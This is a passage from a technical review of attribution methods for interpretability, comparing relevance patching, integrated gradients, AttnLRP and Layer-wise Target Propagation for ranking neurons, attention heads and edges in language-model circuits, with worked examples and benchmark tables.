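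The test is limited by its use of Pythia-70M, which has no gates in its MLPs and only six layers, so errors in the gradient have little room to build up. It also relies on the average of three curves, with no measure of how much they would vary with other examples. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and gated MLPs, and RelP outperformed 10-step IG in almost all settings.

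### The case for integrated gradients, and its cost

Because IG averages slopes along the whole path, it corrects for curvature whatever its source and needs no special rules for each type of layer. In the example with the normalized vector, two steps are enough to get close in every case:

| Patch activation | True change | Frozen scale | IG, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.23 |
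| (0, 4) | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.60 |
| (3, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.43 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

With more steps, the result converges to the true effect. The attributions of entries patched together also add up to their joint effect. Arora, Wu and colleagues prove a similar property, which they call completeness, for RelP with the half rule and frozen attention weights. Their proof concerns a zero baseline, where the shares add up to the score itself. The property can fail for two prompts. In the last row, the RelP estimates of the two entries add up to 0.6, although the score does not change.

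For a single component, however, IG's accuracy has little practical value, because activation patching gives the exact effect with one forward pass, while IG needs a forward and a backward pass for every step. IG saves computation only when the same passes serve many components. Researchers have found several ways to share passes, but these do not all compute the same quantity.

Arora, Wu and colleagues distinguish three versions of IG. IG on activations moves the component from one value to the other and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. This is the version that converges to the effect of activation patching. A program that moves all the components of one layer together needs a separate set of passes for each layer, so 32 layers and 10 steps require 320 forward and 320 backward passes.

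IG on inputs, the version Hanna and colleagues introduced for edges, moves the token embeddings from one prompt to the other. Ten steps then cover every component in the model, but the activations inside the network may not change at a constant rate. Suppose an activation grows from 0 to 1 as the square of the fraction of the distance covered, and the score is the square of the activation. The score rises by 1, entirely through this component. IG on inputs multiplies the total change in activation, 1, by the average slope of the score with respect to the activation, 2/3, and so misses a third of the effect.

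The third version, conductance, multiplies the slope at each step by the change in activation during that step and gives the full 1. It requires no more passes than IG on inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues consider it the most principled of the three but note that recent benchmarks do not use it.

Even so, IG takes a lot of compute in large models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Expected Gradients reduces this by using a single random point on the path for each prompt pair instead of a fixed grid. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) include it among their baselines in *Matryoshka Attribution*. It computes the same quantity as IG on average, so the random errors of single points should largely cancel over hundreds of prompt pairs. For a single prompt, though, one random point is as unreliable as one gradient.

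*When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a third correction, which adds the quadratic part of the error to the estimate. The paper traces most of the error to how the network responds after the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the component's own curvature made the estimates worse. RelP does not have this weakness, because it changes the slope at every operation between the component and the output.

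The quadratic correction can overshoot when the patch is large. For the patch from (3, 4) to (−3, 4), it adds −0.83 to the gradient's −0.77, giving −1.60 instead of the true −1.2. Splitting the patch into two steps and correcting each one gives −1.34. On Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%, according to *When Attribution Patching Lies*. The paper compares this correction with IG and two other methods, but not with RelP.

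### Which prompt supplies the coefficients

RelP multiplies the difference in activations between two prompts by coefficients from one of them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take the coefficients from the original prompt, which matches the direction of their activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this direction noising because it inserts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one activation to its clean value.

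Noising and denoising can give different results even with exact activation patching. Suppose two heads both copy the right name and either is enough for the correct answer. Corrupting one head leaves the answer unchanged, so noising shows no effect for either head. Restoring one head in a corrupted run restores the correct answer, so denoising shows a full effect for both. If the model needs both heads, noising shows a full effect for each and denoising shows none.

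Approximate methods add a second difference because the coefficients depend on the prompt. For example, if a GELU neuron's input is 2 on one prompt and −2 on the other, its output differs by exactly 2.

| Coefficients from the prompt where the input is | True change | Gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.00 | −4.34 | −3.91 |
| −2 | 2.00 | −0.34 | 0.09 |

On the prompt where the neuron is active, both estimates are about twice as large as they should be. On the other prompt, RelP's estimate is close to zero and the gradient's has the wrong sign. Any earlier component that acts by switching this neuron on will therefore look important on the first prompt and nearly irrelevant on the second. The LRP rules do not solve this problem, because a neuron that is off passes almost no relevance back.

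Later work applies RelP in different ways. Li and Subramani run the backward pass on the corrupted prompt and state that this corresponds to patching clean activations into the corrupted run. Arora, Wu and colleagues take the coefficients from the original prompt, as in the first version of the method, but reverse the sign of the difference, so a component that supports the right answer gets a positive score.

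| Version | Coefficients from | Difference in activation | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Original prompt | Patch − original | Ordinary gradient |
| Arora, Wu and colleagues | Original prompt | Original − patch | Frozen |
| Li and Subramani | Corrupted prompt | Clean − corrupted | Frozen |

A result obtained with one version may therefore not hold for another. The last column also matters, because freezing the attention weights removes any credit for changing where a head attends.

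Which prompt is better for computing the coefficients also depends on the score. Li and Subramani use the log-probability of the correct answer instead of a logit difference. If the model chooses between two words and gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, the log-probability is nearly flat, rising at a rate of only 0.01 as the logit difference grows. On a corrupted prompt where that word has a probability of 0.01, the rate is 0.99, so coefficients computed there avoid the flat region. A logit difference has no such region at the output.

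The direction can also confound comparisons between methods. Li and Subramani use edge attribution patching with IG on inputs at five points on the path, starting at the corrupted prompt and stopping one step short of the clean one. Their RelP coefficients come entirely from the corrupted end. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Part of that disagreement could come from measuring the slope at different points, and part from freezing the attention weights, which is done only in RelP.

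The code of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard test for methods that find circuits, has a similar problem. Arora, Wu and colleagues point out that its plain edge attribution patching takes gradients at the original prompt, while its IG version with a single step takes them at the counterfactual prompt. Running the IG version with one step therefore does not reproduce plain edge attribution patching.

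When no matching prompt exists, as with most ordinary text, Arora, Wu and colleagues use zero as the patch activation. A neuron's score is then its relevance, $n(x)\,\rho_n(x)$, and the method takes one forward and one backward pass. These scores measure how much each neuron contributes to the output on one prompt rather than to the difference between two prompts, so components that do the same thing on any similar sentence can also rank highly.

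With a pair of prompts, one can also compute the estimate in both directions. The procedure already runs a forward pass on each prompt, so the second direction needs only one more backward pass if the activations are still in memory. In the GELU example, the two RelP estimates have sizes of 3.91 and 0.09. They average exactly 2, the true change, but only because the inputs 2 and −2 are symmetric. A large gap between the two estimates would still be a useful sign that a component needs checking with activation patching.

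## Ranking heads, neurons and edges to find circuits

One backward pass gives a propagation coefficient for every entry of every activation, or millions of numbers in a large model even for a short prompt. To find a circuit, a researcher sums these coefficients into one score per component, averages the scores over many prompts, keeps the components with the highest scores and checks the result by ablation. The choices at each step can change the circuit as much as the propagation rules can.

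### From scores to a circuit

A neuron at one position has a single activation, so its score is the change in that activation times its coefficient. An attention head outputs a vector at every position, so its score also sums over the entries of the vector and over positions. For $P$ prompt pairs, the average score of a head is

$$S(h) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{t}\sum_{d}\big(z_{td}(x'_p) - z_{td}(x_p)\big)\,\rho_{td}(x_p)$$

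where $z_{td}$ is entry $d$ of the head's output at position $t$. If there is no second prompt, one uses the relevance $z_{td}\,\rho_{td}$ instead of the change.

Averaging can hide components. Suppose three heads have these scores on four prompts:

| Head | Scores | Mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 3 |

Head C affects the output on every prompt, but in a direction that depends on the prompt, so it ranks last by mean effect and first by mean absolute effect. Neither average distinguishes head A, which has a small effect on every prompt, from head B, which matters on only one.

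Scores can also cancel across positions within one prompt. Arora, Wu and colleagues avoid this by treating a neuron at each position as a separate node. This is easy when all prompts follow a template, so that the third word is always a preposition, for example. In ordinary text, positions don't correspond from one prompt to the next.

The circuit can include a fixed number of top-ranked components or all components above a minimum score. Researchers usually try many cutoffs and plot the circuit's faithfulness against its size. They measure faithfulness by ablation on the original model, without the modified backward pass, so errors in the LRP rules can lead to a poor circuit but cannot make it appear faithful.

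### Attention heads in a translation model

Voita and colleagues (2019) ranked attention heads this way to find which ones matter for translation. Their models translated English into Russian, German or French, and the encoder, which reads the English sentence, had six layers of eight heads. For each generated word, they propagated the top logit back to one encoder layer and summed the relevance over the entries of each head's output. They divided each sum by the layer's total and averaged the results over all words generated for a development set.

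Dividing a head's relevance by the layer's total makes heads comparable only within a layer. If four heads have relevances of 6, 1, 1 and 0, their scores are 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 and 0. Relevances of 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 in another layer give the same scores, even though that layer contributes a hundredth as much.

In every layer a few heads had far higher relevance than the rest. Voita and colleagues looked at where these heads attend and found three functions:

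- Positional heads give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads connect words that stand in a grammatical relation. In the English–Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head for linking a verb to its subject was right 77% of the time. Always choosing the most common distance between the two was right 45% of the time.
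- One head in the first layer attends to rare words. In the subtitle model it pointed to the rarest word of the sentence in 66% of cases, leaving aside sentences made up of very common words.

The rare-word head was by far the most relevant in its layer. For other heads, relevance roughly followed how concentrated their attention was. The rare-word head's attention was spread out, so ranking heads by attention weights alone would have missed it.

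The same paper is better known for removing most of the heads, which it did without using relevance. Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. Because a count has no useful gradient, they made each gate a random variable between 0 and 1 and penalized the probability that it was not zero. By the end of training, nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed. On the WMT translation data, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference translation. On subtitles, the loss stayed within 0.25 points with only 4 encoder heads left.

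Pruning removed the positional and syntactic heads last, and a model with 17 heads still had all the functions listed above. This supports the relevance ranking only indirectly, because Voita and colleagues did not remove heads in order of relevance. The encoder also kept learning during pruning, and some positional heads began to track syntax as well. The pruned model shows how few heads the task requires, which may be fewer than the original model used. The ranking relied on the early LRP rules of Ding and colleagues, which can be unstable.

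### The "Arctic" neuron in Phi-1.5

Achtibat and colleagues applied AttnLRP to individual neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model with ungated GELU MLPs. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicts "Arctic". Apart from the first three layers, the neurons most relevant to this word were mostly in the middle of the network, including neuron 3948 in layer 17.

To work out what this neuron does, they collected the sentences from Wikipedia summaries on which it was most active, which were about low temperatures. They then started a backward pass from the neuron's activation, instead of a logit, to see which words had caused it. They also took the dot product of the neuron's output weight vector with the vocabulary vectors, which shows the words it promotes directly. These included "freezing" (1.07), "Arctic" (0.76), "skiing" (0.55) and "Rudolph" (0.39).

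When the model completed "Children love to eat sugar and" with "sweets", neuron 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words about candy, had the highest relevance. Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified the candy neuron on the prompt about ice bears. The model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying neuron 4104 in layer 17, which responds to dryness, thirst and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

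These examples are single prompts, and no success rate is given. The candy example changes two neurons at once, so it does not show the effect of switching off only the cold neuron. Amplifying neurons is also weak evidence for the relevance ranking, because a neuron whose weight vector promotes candy words will produce them if amplified enough, whether or not it was relevant to the original answer. A better test would switch off the most relevant neurons on many prompts and compare the drop in the correct logit with the drop from switching off other active neurons.

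### Subject–verb agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues tested neuron rankings more systematically, on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence templates, they ranked neurons with RelP on 300 prompt pairs, kept the top $k$, and set all other neurons to their average activation on held-out prompts. They then measured the logit difference between the two verb forms. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the templates. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position.

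They also looked at what the neurons in a larger, 500-neuron circuit respond to, using inputs such as "The secretaries near the cars". The important neurons at the subject and the preposition after it are generally in the middle layers and encode whether the noun is singular or plural. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for example, fires on plural nouns in several languages. The important neurons at the last word before the verb are mostly in the final layers and encode the verb's number. This is consistent with a mechanism that first detects the subject's number and later uses it to choose the verb form.

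The test makes the circuit look smaller than the full mechanism for two reasons. The ablation changes only MLP neurons, so every attention head keeps working, including those that carry the subject's number to the end of the sentence. Setting neurons to their average activation also preserves whatever the sentences have in common. A neuron that detects "a verb comes next" on every prompt can be set to its average without hurting performance, so the circuit needs only the neurons that distinguish singular from plural.

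Setting the other neurons to zero would remove this advantage. Arora, Wu and colleagues did so in a version of the test that ranks neurons without a second prompt. MLP neurons still gave smaller circuits than the other choices, and RelP was still better than integrated gradients (IG).

### Why earlier counts were higher

Samuel Marks and co-authors, whose benchmark Arora, Wu and colleagues used, had earlier reported needing about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the performance. Arora, Wu and colleagues probably got a different result mainly because they define a neuron differently. They use the MLP's activations before the matrix $W_2$, and they say earlier comparisons used the entries of its output, after $W_2$.

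For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights of (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, 0.1) adds (1.0, −0.6, 1.6, 0.2) to the residual stream. This counts as one node if nodes are activations and four if they are output entries. In Llama 3.1 8B the output has 4,096 entries, each mixing contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest that activations work better because the activation function applies to each neuron separately, which encourages the network to store one thing per neuron, while nothing similar applies to each output entry.

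Changing only this definition, with IG as the attribution method in both cases, made circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness. The result was similar in Gemma 2 2B. Switching from IG to RelP then closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features. The counts of 1,500 and 200 are not directly comparable because the earlier one comes from Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. The hundredfold reduction is more informative because the model, task and attribution method stayed the same.

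This weakens one argument for sparse autoencoders, that circuits of neurons are too large to study. But 200 neurons are still a lot to interpret by hand, and Arora, Wu and colleagues say that researchers need better ways to group and describe the neurons in such circuits.

### Scores for edges

An edge between two large components, such as a head and a later MLP layer, is easy to score. The score is the change in the head's output, multiplied entry by entry by the coefficients at the MLP's input and summed:

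$$S(s \to t) = \big(z_s(x') - z_s(x)\big)^\top \rho_{\text{in}(t)}(x)$$

One backward pass yields the coefficients at the inputs of all components, and therefore the scores of all edges.

Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this version with Llama 3.1 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better.

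| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG on inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

They call RelP the best method on this benchmark, but its average equals that of plain attribution patching, and they report only the best of several RelP variants. The LRP rules therefore seem to make little difference for edges between whole heads and MLP layers in this model. RelP's advantage over IG in the agreement task appears at the level of single neurons.

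Edges between neurons take more work. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the activations of a source neuron and a later target neuron, and let $R_t$ be the relevance of the target. Arora, Wu and colleagues compute how much of the target's activation comes from the source in the replacement model, and pass on that fraction of the target's relevance:

$$R_{s \to t} = v_s\,\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s}, \qquad \text{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{R_{s \to t}}{v_t}\,R_t$$

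Suppose the source has an activation of 2, and the target has an activation of 3, a relevance of 1.5 and a slope of 0.6 with respect to the source. The source then accounts for 1.2 of the target's activation, or 40%, so 40% of the target's relevance, which is 0.6, flows through the edge. Since $R_t = v_t\,\rho_t$, the target's activation cancels and the flow is $v_s \cdot \partial v_t / \partial v_s \cdot \rho_t$.

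Dividing by $v_t$ keeps the sign of the flow correct when the target's activation is negative. Neurons in gated MLPs can have negative activations and still support the output. If the target's activation is −3 and the source accounts for −1.2 of it, the fraction is again 40% and the flow is again 0.6. Without the division, the edge would wrongly appear to work against the output.

The slope can include indirect paths. Suppose the source also feeds a neuron in a layer between it and the target, which raises the slope of the target from 0.6 to 0.9. The flow becomes 0.9, but 0.3 of it passes through that neuron, which has its own edges, so the graph would count this part twice. Blocking the gradient at all MLP layers between source and target leaves only the direct effect of 0.6.

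Arora, Wu and colleagues compared both versions with IG on inputs. They took the top 1,000 neurons for subject–verb agreement, which allows up to 500,000 edges per prompt, and kept the edges with the largest absolute scores. They removed any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. The version with direct effects did best, with a faithfulness above 80% at about 100,000 edges. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but with at most 500,000 candidates it is at least 20%.

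Even the best graph is therefore far too dense to read. Computing it also takes much more computation than the node scores, because the slopes for each target neuron require a separate backward pass. Arora, Wu and colleagues run these passes one after another, which leaves much of the hardware idle.

### State capitals and addition

They also traced circuits for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers with "Austin". Jack Lindsey and co-authors had studied this task in 2025 using cross-layer transcoders, which are extra networks trained to stand in for a model's MLPs and whose features are easier to read. They found separate groups of features for steps such as recognizing Texas and preparing to name a capital.

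Arora, Wu and colleagues used no second prompt here, so they scored each neuron by its relevance for the sum of the top five logits. They kept neurons whose relevance was at least 0.5% of this sum. This threshold is meaningful only if relevance is conserved. It also excludes neurons that lower the answer's logit, however strongly. They removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every task at many positions.

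For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model in earlier work, were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories of Lindsey and co-authors, who used a different model and different units.

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations of every neuron in a group by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top prediction in the way the group's label suggests. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

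The match with the earlier categories is limited evidence, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions and knew which categories they were looking for. The steering results are better evidence, because suppressing randomly chosen important neurons might well break the answer but would be unlikely to turn "Austin" into the capital of another state.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23, which had the highest relevance in the "say a capital" group, also had a consistent effect beyond the Dallas question. Arora, Wu and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 similar questions. In most of them, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had apparently identified the state but failed to go on to its capital.

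A neuron that matters only when the answer to an addition ends in 7 has a low average relevance over all sums. To find such neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues scored each neuron on 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99 and measured how well its relevance separates sums ending in a given digit from the rest. The measure is the probability that a random sum ending in that digit gives the neuron a higher relevance than a random other sum, so 0.5 means no separation. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron with a value of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Unlike averaging over prompts, this method requires knowing which property to look for.

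### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch and colleagues score components with Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), which has adjustable weights for the paths through an attention head. They describe LTP as passing a target vector backward through the network. The target starts as the vocabulary vector of the answer word, and at each layer LTP adds a vector for the influence that the layer's heads and neurons pass on. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the target at the point where the component writes to the residual stream.

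Suppose the target is (1, 0) at the end of the network and an MLP adds (0.2, 0.5) to it, so that the target below that MLP is (1.2, 0.5). A head that wrote (2, 1) before the MLP has a score of 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.9. Of this, 2 is the head's direct effect on the logit, and 0.9 is its effect through the MLP.

The target vector plays the same role as the coefficient $\rho$ in RelP. LTP freezes the scale of RMSNorm and uses the slope from the origin for SiLU, as the identity rule does. In an MLP, it assigns the gate and the content two weights that sum to 1. By default both are ½, as under the half rule. The default weights for values, queries and keys also match AttnLRP's, and LTP takes its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP. At its default settings, LTP is therefore nearly the same method as AttnLRP in different notation, so its results are also some evidence of how well AttnLRP's rules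 rank components.

Jantsch and colleagues ranked all the heads and MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Known 1000, a set of factual statements to complete, and on indirect object identification. They ran two tests, one setting the top-ranked components to zero, which should remove the correct answer, and one keeping only those components, which should preserve it. The table shows the probability of the correct word in each test, averaged over many cutoffs, and the difference between the two.

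| Ranking | Facts, top removed | Facts, only top kept | Difference | Names, top removed | Names, only top kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.77 | 27.55 | 7.78 | 21.85 | 27.54 | 5.69 |
| Heads by size of activation | 0.66 | 93.43 | 92.77 | 0.15 | 93.07 | 92.92 |
| Attribution patching | 0.00 | 81.39 | 81.39 | 0.00 | 84.39 | 84.39 |
| LTP | 0.00 | 123.50 | 123.50 | 0.00 | 86.87 | 86.87 |

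LTP is clearly best on facts. Values above 100 mean that the kept components give the correct word a higher probability than the full model does, because components that suppress that word are missing. On names, LTP is only slightly better than attribution patching, and both do worse than ranking heads by the size of their activations, which ignores the output. The success of the activation ranking suggests that this test mostly rewards restoring attention heads early. Jantsch and colleagues attribute LTP's lower score on names partly to approximation errors and partly to the fact that it explains a logit and so misses components that suppress competing words.

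Their comparison with activation patching is more informative. They scored all 1,024 attention heads with both methods on 200 indirect object prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, and the two top-20 lists overlapped by 70%. Among the heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and all the signs agreed. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise.

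Jantsch and colleagues used LTP's adjustable weights to test freezing directly. They varied the share of relevance that goes to content (the values, and the ungated factor in the MLP) rather than control (queries, keys and gates). A content share of 100% corresponds to frozen attention weights and gates. On Known 1000, a content share of 50% to 70% worked best for ranking input tokens. For ranking components, the best share was about 20%, and results declined sharply above it. These results are evidence that circuit finding benefits from passing relevance through the attention weights, and even from giving queries and keys more relevance than AttnLRP does.

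However, it comes from one model and one dataset, and it changes attention and gates together. Arora, Wu and colleagues froze the attention weights and still found nearly perfect circuits for subject–verb agreement. But they ranked only MLP neurons and left all the heads in place, so failing to identify a head that directs attention would hardly have hurt their results.

These experiments also show that the softmax rule loses relevance. Jantsch and colleagues found that the bias terms of each layer absorb about 2.3% of the relevance, which they call a small proportion, but this adds up to about 74% over 32 layers. Their measure of the gap between the input relevance and the logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for Gradient×Input. The scores can still give a good ranking, but they could not be used with a cutoff at 0.5% of the logit.

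LTP needs one forward and one backward pass, and it doesn't need a second prompt. On the long passages of SQuAD, it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

### Removing components with little relevance

Components with low relevance scores are candidates for removal. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use LRP scores to prune language models, aiming to run them on devices with little memory and computing power.

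LRP can score single weights as well as neurons, because the proportional rule already computes how much relevance passes along each connection. In the unit with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 2, the first weight carries a relevance of 6 and the second −2. The three uses in the paper's title require different prompts. To compress a model, one would rank components on varied text and remove the lowest-ranked. To find a circuit, one would rank them on prompts for a single task and keep the highest-ranked. To correct an unwanted behaviour, one would rank them on prompts that trigger it and remove the highest-ranked, provided they do not also matter for ordinary text.

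*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work achieved a better balance between accuracy and size in vision networks by scoring their channels with LRP or IG. The paper lists Hatefi and colleagues' work as an IG method, although their abstract names LRP.

Its own method masks one attention head at a time, measures how much the loss on a task rises, and uses the result to decide how many weights to remove from each head. This is feasible for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, but scoring its neurons with one backward pass is far more practical than masking them one at a time.

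Scores for single neurons may be unreliable, though. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) studied models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The score of the final answer token, the obvious one to explain, saturated in every such model, presumably because the answer is nearly certain once the reasoning is written. Pruning with this score ruined the models' reasoning accuracy but barely changed their perplexity, which measures how well they predict ordinary text and is the usual check on a compressed model.

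The paper also found that one cannot locate importance in groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancel out. This contrasts with the earlier result on state capitals, where a single neuron changed most of the answers. Naming a capital takes a few steps at known positions, while a long chain of reasoning probably involves many neurons that can replace one another.

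A related weakness of any ranking is that it scores each component while all the others are present, but the circuit has to work after most of them are removed. Learned masks avoid this by training the gates for all components or edges together, as Voita and colleagues did for heads. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* does this for whole blocks and single neurons in one training run and reports smaller circuits than earlier methods. The training takes much more computation than a backward pass.

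*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair et al., 2025) combines the two approaches by using attribution patching to discard most of the model and then training masks on what is left. This was 46% faster than the baseline algorithms, with no loss of circuit faithfulness. On indirect object identification, it also kept the S-inhibition heads, which attribution patching removes when the circuit has to be very small. These heads steer the attention of later heads away from the repeated name, so that the later heads copy the other name. RelP could replace attribution patching in the first stage, but only a version that passes relevance through the attention weights would be likely to keep such heads.

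## What relevance-based circuits miss and how stable they are

Kevin Wang and co-authors mapped the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 Small in 2023 by intervening on the model's components. On the prompt about Ben and Anna, early heads detect that "Ben" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads then write this information into the residual stream at the last position, where later heads called name movers compute their queries. This lowers the name movers' matching score for "Ben".

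S-inhibition heads affect the output by changing where later heads attend. Freezing the attention weights stops relevance from flowing back through the queries and keys that determine them, so a relevance-based circuit can omit these heads even though the model depends on them.

### Credit for steering another head

Suppose a name mover attends only to the two names. Attending fully to "Anna" would add 4 to the logit difference, and attending fully to "Ben" would subtract 4. On the original prompt, an S-inhibition head lowers the attention score of "Ben" from 0 to −2, while the score of "Anna" is 0. The attention weights are then 0.881 for "Anna" and 0.119 for "Ben", so the name mover contributes 3.05 to the logit difference.

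On the patch prompt, the S-inhibition head lowers the score of "Anna" instead. Patching its output into the original run reverses the two weights, so the name mover contributes −3.05 and the true effect is −6.09. The table compares the true effect with four estimates and repeats the comparison for an S-inhibition head that lowers the score by 10.

| Method | Score lowered by 2 | Score lowered by 10 |
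|---|---|---|
| True effect | −6.09 | −8.00 |
| Frozen attention weights | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary gradient | −3.36 | −0.007 |
| AttnLRP's rules | −0.84 | −0.002 |
| Exact softmax, then gradient | −6.09 | −8.00 |

AttnLRP's softmax rule gives the S-inhibition head some credit, with the right sign. But the half rule applies twice in the backward pass, so the estimate is a quarter of the ordinary gradient's. The name mover's output gets the full −6.09, about seven times as much as the S-inhibition head, although patching either head has the same effect. In the right-hand column the softmax is saturated, and both gradient-based estimates are close to zero.

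The last row is the correction that Kramár and colleagues introduced in AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. For a query $q$ on the original prompt and $q'$ on the patch prompt, it computes

$$\hat{I}(q) = \sum_i \big(a_i(q') - a_i(q)\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

where $a_i(q)$ is the attention weight of token $i$. In the example, the weights change by −0.762 and 0.762 and the slopes are 4 and −4, which gives −6.09.

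A patched key changes the score of one token in the softmax of every position that reads from it. If that score changes by $\Delta$, the new weight follows directly from the old one:

$$a_t' = \frac{a_t\,e^{\Delta}}{1 + a_t\,(e^{\Delta} - 1)}$$

The other weights all have the same denominator. Lowering the score of "Anna" by 4, for example, reduces its weight from 0.881 to 0.119.

One can also add the correction to relevance patching with frozen attention weights. The backward pass still gives a coefficient $\rho$ at the head's output, and the coefficient of the weight $a_i$ is the dot product of $\rho$ with the value vector $v_i$. One can therefore score queries and keys without a second backward pass. If a patch changes both the weights and the values, adding their separate scores leaves out the effect of their interaction.

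However, this scores the name mover's query without identifying the earlier component that produced it. To credit the S-inhibition head, one has to isolate the part of the query change that comes from that head and recompute the softmax with only that part changed. Llama 3.1 8B has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers to score this way, and more pairs if one also scores neurons.

Transformers have few enough attention heads for activation patching, which is often simpler than relevance patching. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to find heads and relevance patching only to find neurons. The interventions can detect heads that act by changing a later query, but relevance patching still gives no credit to neurons that act this way.

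The size of the loss in real models is harder to establish. The correlations with activation patching that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report don't measure it, because their runs kept the ordinary softmax gradient. Jantsch and colleagues got their best component rankings when only about a fifth of the relevance went to content. This suggests the loss can be large, although they varied gates and attention together. The loss should be larger for indirect objects, where swapping the names changes which position a head should read from, than for agreement, where changing the subject's number doesn't change its position.

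### Relevance through later MLP layers

A similar question arises for MLP neurons that influence other MLP neurons. Suppose an early neuron A has an activation of 2. It adds 2 to the score directly and raises the activation of a later neuron B from 2 to 3. B adds twice its activation, or 6, for a total score of 8. One can let relevance flow back to A through B, or block that path by treating the outputs of other MLP layers as constants.

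| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later MLPs open | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Later MLPs blocked | 2 | 6 | 8 |

When the path from A to B is left open, each neuron's score matches the effect of removing that neuron alone. The scores sum to 10, but removing both neurons lowers the output score by only 8, because the 2 that passes from A through B is counted in both scores. Blocking the path brings the sum down to 8, but it gives A only half the effect of removing it, and would give A zero if A acted only through B.

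Each choice can therefore distort a circuit of fixed size. Leaving paths open can fill the circuit with a chain of neurons that all carry the same signal, while blocking paths can leave out the first neuron in that chain.

Arora, Wu and colleagues block the path when they score edges but not when they score neurons. Yao and colleagues also block it when they score neurons, so relevance reaches a layer only through the residual stream and attention. They say both choices are biased, and they tested whether theirs mattered.

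### An agreement circuit with 18 neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues study subject–verb agreement after phrases such as "The guard near the doctors". They use Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons each, and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M. They score each neuron by its relevance to the log-probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, averaged over 400 examples. Scoring every neuron in Pythia-1B at one token position took about 40 seconds on one GPU.

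To test the ranking for the final Pythia-1B, they changed one part of the method at a time and compared the results.

| Change to the method | Shared among top 50 | Shared among top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave later MLPs open | 42 | 356 |
| Use the change in activation between two prompts | 50 | 944 |
| Use integrated gradients with 8 steps | 44 | – |

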